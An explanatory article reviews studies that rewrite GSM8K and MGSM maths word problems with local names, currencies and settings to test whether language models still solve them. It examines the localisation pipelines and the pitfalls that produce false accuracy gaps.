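# Culturally localised rewrites of quantitative problems: testing whether language models still solve them

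## What is being tested, and on which problems

A word problem is a quantitative question told as a short everyday story. The story can be rewritten for another culture, with local names, foods, places and money, without changing the arithmetic. Researchers give language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) both versions and compare how often a model answers each version correctly.

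*Lost in Cultural Translation* (Karim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models that solve a maths problem still solve it when its cultural details change. In one problem, Lisa sells three and a half boxes of chocolate bars and Peter sells four and a half. They sell 64 bars in total, so each box holds 8. The version rewritten for Pakistan replaces Lisa and Peter with Momna Janjua and Yusra Shah, and the chocolate bars with Sai bhaji, a Sindhi dish of spinach and lentils. The numbers and the answer stay the same.

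A person who can do the sum could surely still solve the rewritten problem, although a cook from Karachi might find it odd to count a stewed dish in units, let alone 64 of them. This oddity doesn't affect the arithmetic here, but similar ones do in some other rewrites.

Whether models can solve localised problems matters in practice because people use their own names and currencies when they ask for help. A shopkeeper in Mombasa will ask about a debt in shillings. *Bridging the Culture Gap* (Azime, Belay and colleagues, 2025) notes that native speakers of African languages naturally mention local names, organisations and currencies, so a score on dollar problems may not describe the performance they get. Schools use these models too. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (Suchdev and Lovato, 2026) cites a 2024 OECD survey in which 37% of teachers in member countries already used generative AI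 for their work. In the same year, Khan Academy made its assistant Khanmigo free for teachers in India, in Hindi. If a model gets the rupee version of a problem wrong more often than the dollar version, pupils in India get worse tutoring and probably have no way of noticing.

### GSM8K and its translations

Nearly all of these tests start from GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K), which OpenAI released in 2021. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes the dataset as about 8,500 problems written by people. Each problem takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them. The correct answer to each problem, called the reference answer, is a single number, so a program can check it against a model's answer. The localisation studies draw on the test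 set of 1,319 problems.

The stories in the problems are American. Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free*, point to the names, dollars and baseball tickets. Karim and colleagues searched the whole test set for entities, meaning words or phrases that a local equivalent could replace, and found at least one in 1,198 of the 1,319 problems. About 87% of those 1,198 contain a person's name, so replacing names alone would change most of the test set. About 32% contain a currency sign, 11% a food and 5% a family member, and most other kinds of entity are rarer still.

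Two weaknesses of GSM8K carry over into every localised version. The first is that some problems are faulty. Cobbe and colleagues guessed that fewer than 2% were, but Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rejected 26 of a sample of 300 as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed. In one of them, a farm has ten cattle stalls in the first sentence and twenty in the next, and changing the names would not fix that. The second weakness is that the problems have become easy. By early 2025 leading models scored about 95%, and some developers had stopped reporting the score. This is partly an advantage for a localisation test, since a model that solves almost every original has plenty of room to do worse on the rewrites. But the differences between strong models then depend on a handful of problems, a few of which may be faulty.

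For other languages, the usual source is MGSM, the Multilingual Grade School Math benchmark, introduced in *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022). Professional translators put the first 250 GSM8K test problems into ten languages, including French, Chinese, Bengali and Swahili. In *IrokoBench*, Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024) created AfriMGSM by having professional translators put the same 250 problems into more African languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. The translators worked mostly from English, but used a French version for Ewe, Lingala and Wolof.

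The translators kept the characters from the English problems. A woman in the Swahili MGSM is named Carla, and when Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers for better names in *MGSM-Pro*, one suggestion was Zainabu. They say that names in both collections were often English names respelled by sound. The translators kept such details so that only the language would differ, which lets researchers compare Swahili with English directly. But a high score in Swahili is then a score on problems with names like Carla and amounts in dollars. Azime and colleagues found that about 86% of AfriMGSM contains at least one name, organisation or currency that they could have replaced.

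### Translation, localisation and its depths

Translation changes the language of a problem but keeps the original names, places and currency. Localisation replaces culturally specific content with local equivalents, and can be done in any language, including English. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as separate dimensions. In its example, an egg farmer, Lloyd of Toulouse, sells his eggs for 5 dollars a dozen. The translations keep his name and city, but the localised Egyptian version has Metwally of Cairo, who charges in pounds, and the Moroccan one has Ibrahim of Marrakech, who charges in dirhams.

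Two dimensions give four versions of any problem. Azime and colleagues print all four for a question about a loan, which opens like this:

| | Original names and money | Local names and money |
|---|---|---|
| English | Mandy owes Benedict $100 | Camari owes Julani shilingi 100 |
| Swahili | Mandy anadaiwa $100 na Benedict | Camari anadaiwa shilingi 100 na Julani |

Moving along a row changes the entities but keeps the language fixed, while moving down a column changes only the language. The top left and bottom right cells differ in both, so comparing them cannot show which change caused a drop.

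Localisation can also go more or less deep. Suchdev and Lovato take from the educator Zaretta Hammond a distinction between surface culture, such as food, dress and names, and deep culture, the unspoken norms by which people deal with one another. For word problems three depths are handier:

- **Names and currency.** Mandy becomes Camari and dollars become shillings. Nothing happens differently in the story.
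- **Settings.** The place, the goods or the occasion changes as well. A baseball ticket has to become a ticket to something that people in the new place go to see.
- **Practices.** The things people do in the story, and the rules they do them by, come from the new culture.

A rewrite can adapt a problem's surface details without adapting its deeper cultural features. In one GSM8K story, the tooth fairy pays a girl named Sharon for her lost teeth at several different rates. When Suchdev and Lovato had Anthropic's Claude adapt it for Sicilian pupils, Sharon became Carmela and the dollars became euros, but the tooth fairy stayed. Across three leading models and seven languages, they found that names, foods and money changed, while deeper features such as the system of school grades mostly stayed the same. Their paper takes its title from one kind of failure, in which an Easter egg hunt became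 an activity for Eid, keeping the Easter custom but attaching it to a Muslim festival.

Most tests of problem-solving make fairly shallow cultural changes, some of them deliberately. Azime and colleagues replaced only names, organisations and currencies, because new animals and foods tended to produce sentences that made little sense. Karim and colleagues worked with 54 types of entity, including family terms, animals and festivals. Both count as cultural adaptation, but they test slightly different things.

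### The same-answer assumption

Tomar and colleagues write down what all these tests have in common. Let Q be the set of original problems and Qᶜ the set rewritten for culture c, where each rewrite means the same as its original apart from surface cues such as names, currencies and scenarios. For a model M and a prompt P (the instructions that come with the problem), the accuracy gap is

Δ(c) = Acc(M, P, Q) − Acc(M, P, Qᶜ)

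where Acc is the percentage of problems solved. A model that solves 90% of the originals and 86% of the Korean versions has a gap of 4 percentage points for Korea. A negative gap means that it did better on the rewrites.

The testers reuse the reference answer from each original problem instead of working out a new one for the rewrite, on the assumption that the same structure must give the same answer. That holds only if the rewrite preserves every detail of the story that the solver needs, and some of those details never appear in the text. For example, solving some GSM8K problems requires knowing how many days are in a week.

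A pet-shop problem shows how localisation can go wrong. The original asks how many legs 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds have in total, which is 20 + 8 + 20 = 48. For the Somali version, Karim and colleagues kept the English sentence but replaced the animals with *maroodi* (elephants), *shabeel* (leopards) and *gorgor* (a large bird of prey). The answer is still 48, but the solver now has to know that a *gorgor* has two legs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, took it for a giraffe, gave it four legs, and correctly added the resulting numbers to get 68. Karim and colleagues classify this as a failure to connect a cultural term with its meaning. That is a fair description, but it is a vocabulary failure, and the original problem did not test vocabulary.

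### Two readings of a drop

When accuracy falls on localised problems, then, the fault may lie with the model or with the rewrite.

If it lies with the model, the likely charge is surface matching: the model solved the original through its resemblance to familiar text, and a change of wording broke the solution. The opposite ability is scenario transfer, where a model applies the same quantitative structure correctly in a different setting. Surface matching is a plausible worry because of how models take in text. A model reads tokens, which are chunks of text such as a common short word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Unfamiliar names tend to break into more of them. Karim and colleagues changed only the names in a problem about household chores, with Moldovan names in place of Amalia, Megan and Dior, and the count went from 104 tokens to 109. To a human reader it is the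 same problem, but the model receives a different string. (Whether the extra tokens cause any errors is another matter, and a count like this cannot settle it.)

The original problem was probably also in the model's training data, since developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text and GSM8K has been online, with answers, since 2021. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a check for memorised test problems in four small models. On GSM8K, one of them, Falcon3-3B-Instruct, had a contamination score of 78.1%, compared with 1.3% for Pythia-1.4B, an older model whose training text predates the wide circulation of GSM8K. After a minimal change to the problems' wording, the score was zero for every model. This is strong evidence that the models had memorised the particular text, but it doesn't prove that they can't solve the problems in other words, since a model that has memorised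 a problem may still be able to solve it.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, took a different approach and commissioned new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models did up to 8% worse on them, though many of the leading ones showed little sign of a drop. *Excess Separability* (2026) objects that such a gap could equally be due to memorisation or to a new set that is slightly harder or imperfectly matched. Each localised problem is paired with its original, which leaves less room for a mismatch but, as the *gorgor* example shows, doesn't rule one out.

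Earlier researchers had altered known problems to test for this, for instance by adding an irrelevant sentence. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with labelled blanks, then generated 50 versions of each. Changing the numbers lowered models' accuracy more than changing the names. Karim and colleagues adopted the template format and filled the blanks with details from six other countries.

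A model's written working can help distinguish the two readings. In step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate results before it answers. For example, if Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, the model writes that two cans make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, then answers 11. The steps matter a good deal to accuracy. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a small 2021 model to give only the final answer, its score dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%. Current models mostly work in steps without being asked. In a localisation test, the steps can also show where a story went wrong, as they did with the giraffe.

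The clearest example of a test producing a gap by itself comes from translated problems in which the names had not been changed. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on MGSM and found it 17.6 points worse in French than in English. Most of this gap came from marking and translation errors rather than weaker arithmetic in French. French writes two thousand as 2.000, and the marking program read the dot as a decimal point. Fixing number formats alone recovered about 10 points. Some of the translations were also wrong. In German, for example, a question about how many girls were *not* in the scouts had lost its "not". With the questions and the marking repaired, the French gap was 1.2 points, or three problems out of 250.

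## Writing the localised versions

Some of the false French gap came from mistakes in problems that had only been translated. Localising a problem can introduce more mistakes, because someone has to decide which words in the story are cultural, find suitable words from the other country and fit them in without disturbing the rest. Researchers have divided this work between people, scripts and language models in several ways, and how they divide it largely determines what a "Somali" or "Korean" problem in their results contains.

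### A template and a dictionary

Karim and colleagues kept their problems in English, and found the entities and replaced them in separate steps. They marked the entities in 200 GSM8K problems by hand, turned seven of those problems into templates, and used the seven as worked examples in a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o then listed the entities in each of the 1,319 problems and wrote a template for it, so that "Lisa and Peter are selling chocolate bars" became "{Person name} and {Person name} are selling {food items}". They dropped the 121 problems that had nothing to replace.

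The templates use 54 types of entity, but a few types account for nearly all the cultural changes. The rewrites mostly change people's names, and often the currency too. Besides the person names, currency signs and foods already counted, only currency names (20.7% of the problems) and shops and other businesses (5.7%) appear in more than 5% of the problems. Animals appear in 2.3%, and several types, such as newspapers and kinds of tea, appear in just one problem each (0.1%).

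GPT-4o made a fair number of mistakes in the templates. In a random sample of 130 problems, two of the paper's authors independently judged 73.8% and 79.2% of the templates free of error, while GPT-4o judged 66.2% of them free of error. It had missed entities, mislabelled them or marked ordinary words as cultural. A single missed entity can spoil a problem, for instance by leaving a dollar sign in a story about rupees. The team then corrected the whole dataset in several rounds, with GPT-4o looking for the kinds of error they had found and people reading the results, so the finished problems should contain fewer errors than the sample did. Anyone who uses this method without the corrections should expect about one template in four to be wrong.

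The team compiled a dictionary of local words for each country by hand, using web searches, Wikipedia, national websites and blogs. Types of words that come up often need more entries. The Pakistani dictionary, for example, has a long list of names but only one currency. Compiling by hand is slow, but it means someone looks at every word before it goes into a problem.

The compilers started with Pakistan because they know it at first hand. For the other inhabited continents, they looked for poor countries that AI developers were likely to have neglected, and chose Somalia, Moldova, Haiti, Suriname and Solomon Islands. This is a sensible choice for testing whether unfamiliar culture makes problems harder for models. But for most of the six countries, the compilers worked from websites and had little experience of their own to help them notice when a word was odd.

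A script then fills the blanks. Lisa and Peter both have the label "Person name", so each problem has a list of positions showing which blanks belong to whom. With words counted from zero, Lisa is at positions 0 and 10 and Peter is at 2 and 21. The script puts Momna Janjua in both of Lisa's positions and Yusra Shah in both of Peter's. No language model edits the text at this stage, so the number of chocolate bars stays 64 even if the bars are replaced with another item.

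The script's weakness is that it relies only on labels, and a label such as "food items" covers both a chocolate bar and a spinach stew. In another problem, a boy called Conor goes to the beach every day and counts the people there. In the Somali version, he is called Saxardiid and the beach becomes a *tuulo*, which is a village. The script also doesn't account for gender. In the Moldovan version of the household chores problem, Aleksandr mows the lawn, "which took her 4 hours". The same version contains the phrase "Aleksandr work" because the possessive ending was removed along with the original name.

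The script also seems to have damaged the spacing. A problem about a birthday party asks for ".75 gift bags" per guest, and the version for Suriname reads ". 75 gift bags". An error caused by that extra space would have nothing to do with the cultural change. A control rewrite made by the same script, but with American names, would have the same stray spaces and would show how much they lower accuracy.

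### Letting a model fill the blanks

Tomar and colleagues replaced the hand-made dictionary with language models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash turned each problem into a template, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini proposed words for the blanks, and a script inserted them. They made versions for India, China, Japan and Korea, and a pan-African version that draws on Kenya, Tanzania, Morocco and Nigeria. This is much quicker than compiling dictionaries. It may also produce better sentences, because the model can use the template as context and so could pick a food that is sold in boxes when the problem mentions boxes.

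Their title mentions changes to both entities and scenarios, and their definition of a localised problem includes both. But they prompted GPT-4o-mini to replace named entities that don't suit the culture and to change nothing else, giving a person's name, the currency and units as examples. Gemini had also blanked out some culturally specific activities, so a baseball game could perhaps become a cricket match, but any activity that Gemini left in the text stays the same. In the only problem that the paper shows for every culture, Jim watches television for two hours and then reads for half as long. His name changes to Rohan, Musa, Li, Sujin or Ken, but the activities don't change. Scores on this dataset are therefore mainly evidence of how models handle changes to names and money.

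The dataset also keeps all 1,319 problems for each culture, including those with nothing to replace, which would be about 9% of them by Karim and colleagues' count. Unchanged problems can add to the accuracy gap only by chance, so a real gap of 4 points on the changed problems would show up as about 3.6 points on the whole set. This small effect makes the two datasets slightly harder to compare.

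Three annotators, all computer science graduate students of Indian origin, checked the problems for all five cultures. They could notice a wrong number in any version, but their approval is weaker evidence that a Korean name suits a Korean story or that people in Nigeria eat a particular food.

### When the language changes as well

Pasting words into a sentence works well enough in English, where little else in the sentence has to change. In Arabic, a verb takes a different form for a woman than for a man, and many other languages have similar rules. Three groups have handled this problem in different ways.

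Azime and colleagues have a model translate the altered story afresh. Their pipeline starts from the English text and its professional Swahili translation in AfriMGSM. A model picks out the names, organisations and currencies in the English, and a program looks up local replacements and swaps them in. In a problem where Mandy owes Benedict $100, Mandy becomes Camari, Benedict becomes Julani and the dollar becomes the *shilingi*. Google's Gemini then translates the altered English, using the original English and its Swahili translation as a single worked example (one-shot prompting). The example keeps the model close to the professional translator's wording, so that ideally the two Swahili versions differ only in their names, organisations and currencies.

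Several of the team's choices seem meant to avoid problems with the dictionary method. Volunteers supplied the local names, and the team asked for unisex ones so that no pronoun could be wrong. The team left foods and animals unchanged so that the problems would still make sense, although the pipeline could have replaced them. They also limited each problem to one currency, because two would raise the question of an exchange rate.

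After the retranslation, a program checks that the old entities are gone, that the new ones are present, and that the text is close to the plain translation in length and wording. If a problem fails, the pipeline returns the plain translation. People then checked the whole test set, which has 250 problems in each of 18 languages. All the languages go through an English text with the entities already swapped, so the checkers only had to compare the entities with the list of replacements. This makes checking practical in languages that few researchers read, but a person who compares only the entities may well miss a sentence that the retranslation has damaged.

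The fallback to the plain translation keeps garbled problems out of the test, so Azime and colleagues say it adds no noise. But it leaves unlocalised problems in the "localised" set, on top of the roughly 14% that had no suitable entity to begin with. These unchanged problems pull the measured gap towards zero. A tester who uses this method should count the problems that fell back, and ideally report the gap on the changed problems alone.

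They also compared the pipeline with a simple request to Gemini to localise each problem. Three annotators marked the results as valid or invalid localisations. The annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 for the pipeline and 0.84 for the simple request (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The pipeline produced clearly more valid problems. The simple request worked when a name had a direct counterpart in the other language, but Gemini often returned a translation that kept the original entities.

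The pipeline makes its own mistakes, such as treating "Dr. Wertz's School" as a person or replacing the school with another kind of organisation. Its makers therefore recommend it mainly for producing training data, and prefer human localisation when there is money to pay for it.

Abo Mokh and colleagues hired professionals to translate 250 problems from a corrected edition of MGSM into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and into the dialects of Egypt, Jordan, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. Each variety had a translator and a separate reviewer, who were paid $15 an hour and were not allowed to use automatic translation.

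Native speakers on the research team then checked the professional translations. In the Saudi version, 10 of the 250 problems needed major edits or a new translation, compared with 124 (49.6%) in the Modern Standard Arabic version. Usually, the translator had misunderstood an English phrase for a mathematical relationship.

They localised the problems only after that. They put labelled blanks into the Modern Standard Arabic text, partly with an automated script, and carried them over to the dialect versions. Each character's label gives a gender and a number, so two men in one story become "person_m_1" and "person_m_2" and their names can't be swapped. They changed names, places, currencies and numerals. Lloyd's 252 eggs appear as ٢٥٢ in every version except the Moroccan one, because Moroccans write 252. In the Modern Standard Arabic version, which belongs to no single country, Lloyd becomes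 Musa but still farms in Toulouse and charges dollars.

This order of work helps the test because the plain and localised versions share the same corrected translation and differ by only about six words on average. The team could also make versions that changed only the names, or only the money, to measure the effect of each kind of change separately. Fifty-one problems had nothing to localise beyond the numerals. In a final check, human readers found 47 wrong names across all the varieties, under 1% of the replacements. Many of these errors came from a script written on the assumption that each name occurs only once in a story.

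Xu and colleagues wanted many versions of each problem, with different numbers as well as different names. They made English templates for 248 of the 250 MGSM problems, leaving out two that contain no digits. A Gemini model then marked the corresponding names and numbers in the existing translations, with instructions not to reword anything, and native speakers corrected its work. They had to correct 4.4% of the templates in Chinese and 72.4% in Swahili, and the figures for Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi were almost as high. The checking seems necessary given these error rates, and it took nearly 12 hours per language, which is not much labour for 248 reusable templates.

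The same native speakers supplied the names by filling in eight lists: male, female and family names, and names for cities, mountains, cats, dragons and dinosaurs. If a language had no names for some category, they could use English ones. This is probably the most reliable source of names in any of these studies, because the people choosing them use the language themselves. But only the names are localised. In the template shown in the paper, a woman with a local name still bakes muffins and sells her ducks' eggs at a farmers' market for dollars.

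### Asking a model to localise freely

The simplest method is to ask a model to adapt a problem for another country without saying how, which is probably what a teacher would do. Suchdev and Lovato examined the results of this method on 60 GSM8K problems, chosen to cover 52 kinds of entity, using Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They told each model that it was an elementary school maths teacher in a particular country, and asked it to translate the problem and adapt it to the pupils' culture. They did not specify what to change. The target languages were Bengali, Hindi and Punjabi for pupils in India, Sindhi and Urdu for pupils in Pakistan, and Sicilian and standard Italian for pupils in Italy.

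This produced 1,260 problems. The 60 originals mention 309 entities, and with seven languages and three models that makes 6,489 cases in which a model had to do something with an entity. The auditors gave each case one of five labels:

- **Preserved:** the tooth fairy is still the tooth fairy.
- **Localised:** Sharon becomes Carmela.
- **Generalised:** a vaguer word of the same type replaces the original.
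- **Type changed:** the new word is of a different type, as when a dollar sign becomes the word "euro".
- **Missing:** the entity has disappeared.

GPT-4.1 suggested which words in the new problem corresponded to which in the old, and a person checked the matches and assigned the labels. A second person independently labelled 966 cases and agreed on 91%, with a kappa of 0.86. Neither knows Bengali, Italian or Sicilian, so for those languages they relied on Google's translations back into English and on colleagues who knew the language or region. Their not knowing the languages matters less because the labels record only what kind of change took place, not whether the new word was a good choice or whether the problem still had the same answer.

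All three models made the same type of change in 62.5% of cases, but also chose the same word in only 33.5%. Claude and GPT-4.1 were the most alike, and even they chose the same word just under half the time. Claude localised the most and GPT-4.1 preserved the most. Much of this disagreement is harmless, since an Italian pupil loses nothing if one model renames Sarah as Giulia and another as Chiara. It matters to someone building a test, though, because two models will produce different "Italian" datasets, and a difference between scores on them may come from the rewriting.

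**How much variety survives.** The auditors measured variety by entropy. If a word makes up a share *p* of all the words of its kind, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

with the sum running over all the different words. Suppose four problems have the heroes Lisa, Peter, Mandy and Sharon. Each name has a share of one quarter, and the entropy is 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2 bits. If the rewritten problems call them Ali, Ali, Ayesha and Ayesha, there are two names with a share of one half each, and the entropy is 1 bit. With three Alis and one Ayesha it would be 0.81. For words that are equally common, losing one bit means having half as many of them.

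Entropy fell in all 21 combinations of model and language. The average loss over all categories ranged from 0.06 bits for Sicilian with Gemini to 0.30 bits for Hindi with Gemini. Allowing for the small sample made the overall loss slightly larger, and the confidence interval for the change lay entirely below zero in all but two combinations, Italian with Gemini and Sicilian with Gemini.

These averages look small because most categories hardly changed. Personal names lost 2.64 bits, equivalent to going from fifty equally common names to about eight. In the Pakistani languages, money also lost a lot, nearly one bit, but that loss matters less if the rewrites merely replaced several ways of writing dollars with one way of writing rupees.

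Names such as Ali probably recur because each prompt covers only one problem, so the model has no record of the names it used in earlier ones. A tester can avoid this by supplying a list of names, as several of the pipelines above do.

**What the models change.** For each type of entity, Suchdev and Lovato subtracted the share of cases the models preserved from the share they localised. A score of +1 means the models always localised it, and −1 means they always left it alone. Names of currencies scored 0.94, people 0.92 and foods 0.79. Meals such as breakfast scored −1, and roles such as "student" −0.98. Units of measurement scored near zero because the models localised them in 38% of cases and kept them in 45%. This inconsistency should worry a tester more than the repeated names, because changing a unit can change the answer.

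The changes were shallow. For example, the models always kept the American term "third-graders", though these pupils are in *terza elementare* in Italy, Class 3 in Pakistan and Standard 3 in India.

The prompt for Bengali said that the teacher and pupils were in India, where people pay in rupees. In 77 of 101 cases involving money (76.2%), the models used the taka, the currency of Bangladesh. In Hindi they used rupees every time. One Bengali version also replaced a Western song with "Amar Sonar Bangla", the national anthem of Bangladesh, though the song arguably suits an Indian setting because Rabindranath Tagore of Calcutta wrote it. The models seem to have followed the language and ignored the country. The sums still work in taka, so checking the arithmetic would not catch the error, and a researcher would then report results for "India" on problems set in Bangladesh.

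The egg hunt at Eid in the Urdu and Sindhi versions is a different kind of mistake. The models changed the festival but kept an activity that doesn't belong to it. Pipelines that replace one labelled word at a time can make the same mistake. In a problem adapted by Karim and colleagues, for example, a character gives a relative an Eid getaway instead of the original anniversary trip.

These results come from three models from mid-2025, run with one prompt and one randomness setting. Newer models have replaced all three and may well use the right currency for Kolkata. A more careful prompt might also have helped at the time. The audit is good evidence that fluent, plausible rewrites can hide errors of this kind, but weaker evidence of how often a current model makes them.

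### In the classroom

It is harder to tell how often teachers use models in this way, because the 37% of teachers in the OECD survey were using generative AI for work of any kind. Suchdev and Lovato also cite the Indian government's statement that its national education council has used AI to translate textbooks for the first two grades from English into 22 Indian languages. That is large-scale translation, but the figure doesn't show whether anyone changed the stories. According to UNESCO guidance from 2023, which they also cite, fewer than 10% of educational institutions had formal rules on AI at the time.

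Teachers who want local word problems can use models to write them, but as of 2023 few schools had rules for checking the results. Teachers have reason to want such problems, because Ntumi and colleagues (2026), whom the audit also cites, found that unfamiliar settings made word problems take more mental effort to solve and that familiar settings made them clearer and more engaging.

A teacher who adapts one problem for a class she knows will probably notice an egg hunt at Eid. She is less likely to notice the same few names recurring over a school year, and she can't see that from a single worksheet. Suchdev and Lovato recommend that someone who knows the culture review the output, and they plan a survey in which native speakers of all seven languages will judge the problems. Until there are such results, the audit can't show whether pupils find the rewritten problems any better than the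 originals.

### Cost, control and depth

| Method | Cost | Control over the text | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary and script (Karim and colleagues) | A hand-made dictionary for each country, plus rounds of correction | Numbers safe; grammar and sense are not | Names and money, some foods, places and relatives |
| Model-filled template (Tomar and colleagues) | Low, apart from checking | Script keeps the frame; a model picks the words | Mostly names and money |
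| Swap and retranslation (Azime and colleagues) | Lists from volunteers, plus checking | Automatic checks, with the plain translation as a fallback | Names, organisations, money |
| Professional translation, then blanks (Abo Mokh and colleagues) | Highest: translator, reviewer and in-house check for each variety | High | Names, places, money, numerals |
| Native name lists (Xu and colleagues) | About 12 hours of checking per language | High | Names |
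| Free request (Suchdev and Lovato) | Almost nothing to produce, a lot to check | Low | Anything, but mostly names, foods and money |

Localisation involves a trade-off between control and depth. Replacing only labelled words makes it fairly easy to say what differs between two versions, which is very useful for measuring an accuracy gap. But this method can't turn a tooth fairy into whatever a child in Karachi expects when a tooth falls out, because that may require changing what happens in the story. Asking a model to rewrite a problem freely allows such changes, but the models in the audit seldom made them, so this approach gives up control without gaining much depth.

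For a test in English, the cheapest sound choice is probably a script with better labels than the first scripts had. The labels would mark names by gender and identify foods that come in countable pieces, and a native speaker would check the dictionary. For a test in another language, the Arabic procedure is the best choice if the budget allows, because it produces a plain and a localised version of the same corrected translation. If the budget is too small, retranslation is adequate, provided that the tester counts the fallbacks and has somebody read the finished sentences.

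## Checking that the rewritten problem is still the same problem

Proofreading will catch bad grammar, but a grammatical rewrite can still pose a different problem from the original. Even a few such rewrites matter, because the accuracy gaps in these tests are small. Suppose 12 of 1,198 rewrites no longer have their original answer, and a model solved all 12 originals. Marking it against the old answers then produces a gap of about one percentage point, even if the model solves the rewrites as well as it solved the originals.

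In their appendix, Karim and colleagues print some original problems next to their rewrites, with a model's working for each, and explain what they think went wrong. They attribute most of the failures to culture, but working through the problems by hand often suggests a more mundane explanation.

### Who goes on the getaway

In one original problem, Tom gives his wife an anniversary getaway. Plane tickets cost $5,000 each, the hotel charges 20% more than its usual $1,500 a day, and they stay for three days. Two tickets cost $10,000 and three days at $1,800 cost $5,400, so the trip costs $15,400.

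In the Solomon Islands version, Mary gives her *tambu man* (father-in-law) a Christmas getaway at the same prices in local dollars. GPT-4o counted one ticket and answered 10,400. In the Pakistani version, a man treats his *jija* (brother-in-law) to a getaway for Eid, and models again counted one traveller.

Karim and colleagues conclude that models can reason about a husband and wife but struggle with non-Western family structures. Yet GPT-4o understood the family relationship, writing that Mary was paying for a father-in-law and that it would therefore assume a single ticket. The rewrite changed the inference about who travels. The original problem never states that Tom goes too, but readers assume it because couples normally spend an anniversary together. Readers have no such reason to assume this when the ticket is a Christmas present for a father-in-law, who might well go alone.

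The reference answer is also defensible. In the rewrite, tickets still cost 5,000 "each" and "they" stay for three days, which suggests more than one traveller. The second could be Mary or her mother-in-law. If all three go, the answer is 20,400. Because the problem has three defensible answers, a model that misses the reference answer hasn't been shown to reason badly about Solomon Islanders.

An American version in which Tom gives his father-in-law a Christmas getaway, priced in US dollars, would help find the cause of the error. If models also count one ticket in that version, the change of relative is enough to explain it.

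### Elephants in the pet shop

The pet-shop problem has a different fault. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistook a *gorgor* (a bird of prey) for a giraffe and counted 68 legs instead of 48. It also mistranslated *maroodi* (elephant) as "camel", but this didn't affect the answer because camels and elephants have the same number of legs. The solver therefore needs to know only how many legs each animal has.

Karim and colleagues report that every model solved the original problem but that models consistently failed the Somali version. They suggest that the models relied on familiar patterns from their training data. The printed answer is poor evidence for this, because a model that relied on its memory of the original problem would have given the correct answer, 48. Claude seems to have mistranslated an unfamiliar word.

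An English reader who knows no Somali would also have to guess. The sentence doesn't resemble what a Somali person would write either, since someone who can write the rest of it in English would probably write "elephants" too. A tester who wants to know whether models can count legs in a Somali setting should write the whole problem in one language. Mixed-language text is also worth testing, but a failure on it shouldn't count as a failure in arithmetic.

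The reference answer also stayed correct partly by luck. The label "animal" doesn't specify how many legs the animal must have. If the script had replaced the ten birds with camels, the correct answer would have become 68, and the marking program would have marked that answer wrong.

### A tenth of a gourde

In one problem, John fills a 6 by 4 by 5 foot pool at "$.1" per cubic foot. The volume is 120 cubic feet, so he pays $12. In the Haitian version, the price is "HTG .1" (HTG is the Haitian gourde). GPT-4o treated the price as one whole gourde per cubic foot and answered 120.

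Karim and colleagues suggest that models expect whole numbers because Haitians rarely use fractions of a gourde, due to inflation. That could be right. A tenth of a gourde is worth less than a tenth of a US cent, and a person who saw that price might suspect a misprint. But the replacement also put a space between the currency and the decimal point. A dot after an abbreviation can look like the end of the abbreviation, as in "Rs. 1" for one rupee.

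Two more versions would help to separate these explanations. If GPT-4o still answers 120 when the price is "HTG 0.10", the currency probably caused the mistake, and if it answers 120 when the price is "USD .1", the punctuation probably did. GPT-4o's answer was wrong in either case, because the correct answer is still 12, but it is unclear whether the mistake has anything to do with Haiti.

Keeping the numbers while changing the currency produces odd prices throughout these sets. In the version for Suriname, party gift bags cost 2 Surinamese dollars each, a few US cents. The 64 *Sai bhaji* are similarly odd, though Karim and colleagues report no wrong answer for that problem. An implausible quantity probably does little harm when the text can be read only one way. It matters more when a solver has to decide whether a dot is a decimal point, because people (and perhaps models) judge that by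 which price seems likely.

### Pronouns, spaces and plain slips

The mismatched pronouns in the printed problems don't affect the answers. Mary gives a getaway to "his" *tambu man*, and in a Moldovan problem Gheorghe takes a history test on which "she" answers 80% of some questions correctly. In other problems, the answer could depend on the pronoun. Suppose Ana has 9 stickers, Ben has 5, and she gives him 2, so Ben then has 7. If the two become Gheorghe and Ion, and the problem says "he gives him 2", it is unclear who gave the stickers away, so the problem has no single answer.

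The gift-bag problem from Suriname has stray spaces in "1 / 4" and ". 75". In the original, Christina invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come, so she buys 12 bags for $24. In the rewritten version, Claude first subtracted the quarter who wouldn't come, leaving 12 guests, and then multiplied by 0.75 again to get 9 bags and a cost of 18.

Karim and colleagues interpret this as cultural adaptation changing how the model solves a problem. But the only cultural changes are the hostess's name and the currency, and neither affects whether to subtract the absent guests twice. The original wording already makes that mistake easy, because it mentions the absent quarter after allowing for it. The stray spaces may have contributed, and so may chance, since the team counted a problem as failed if any of three attempts was wrong.

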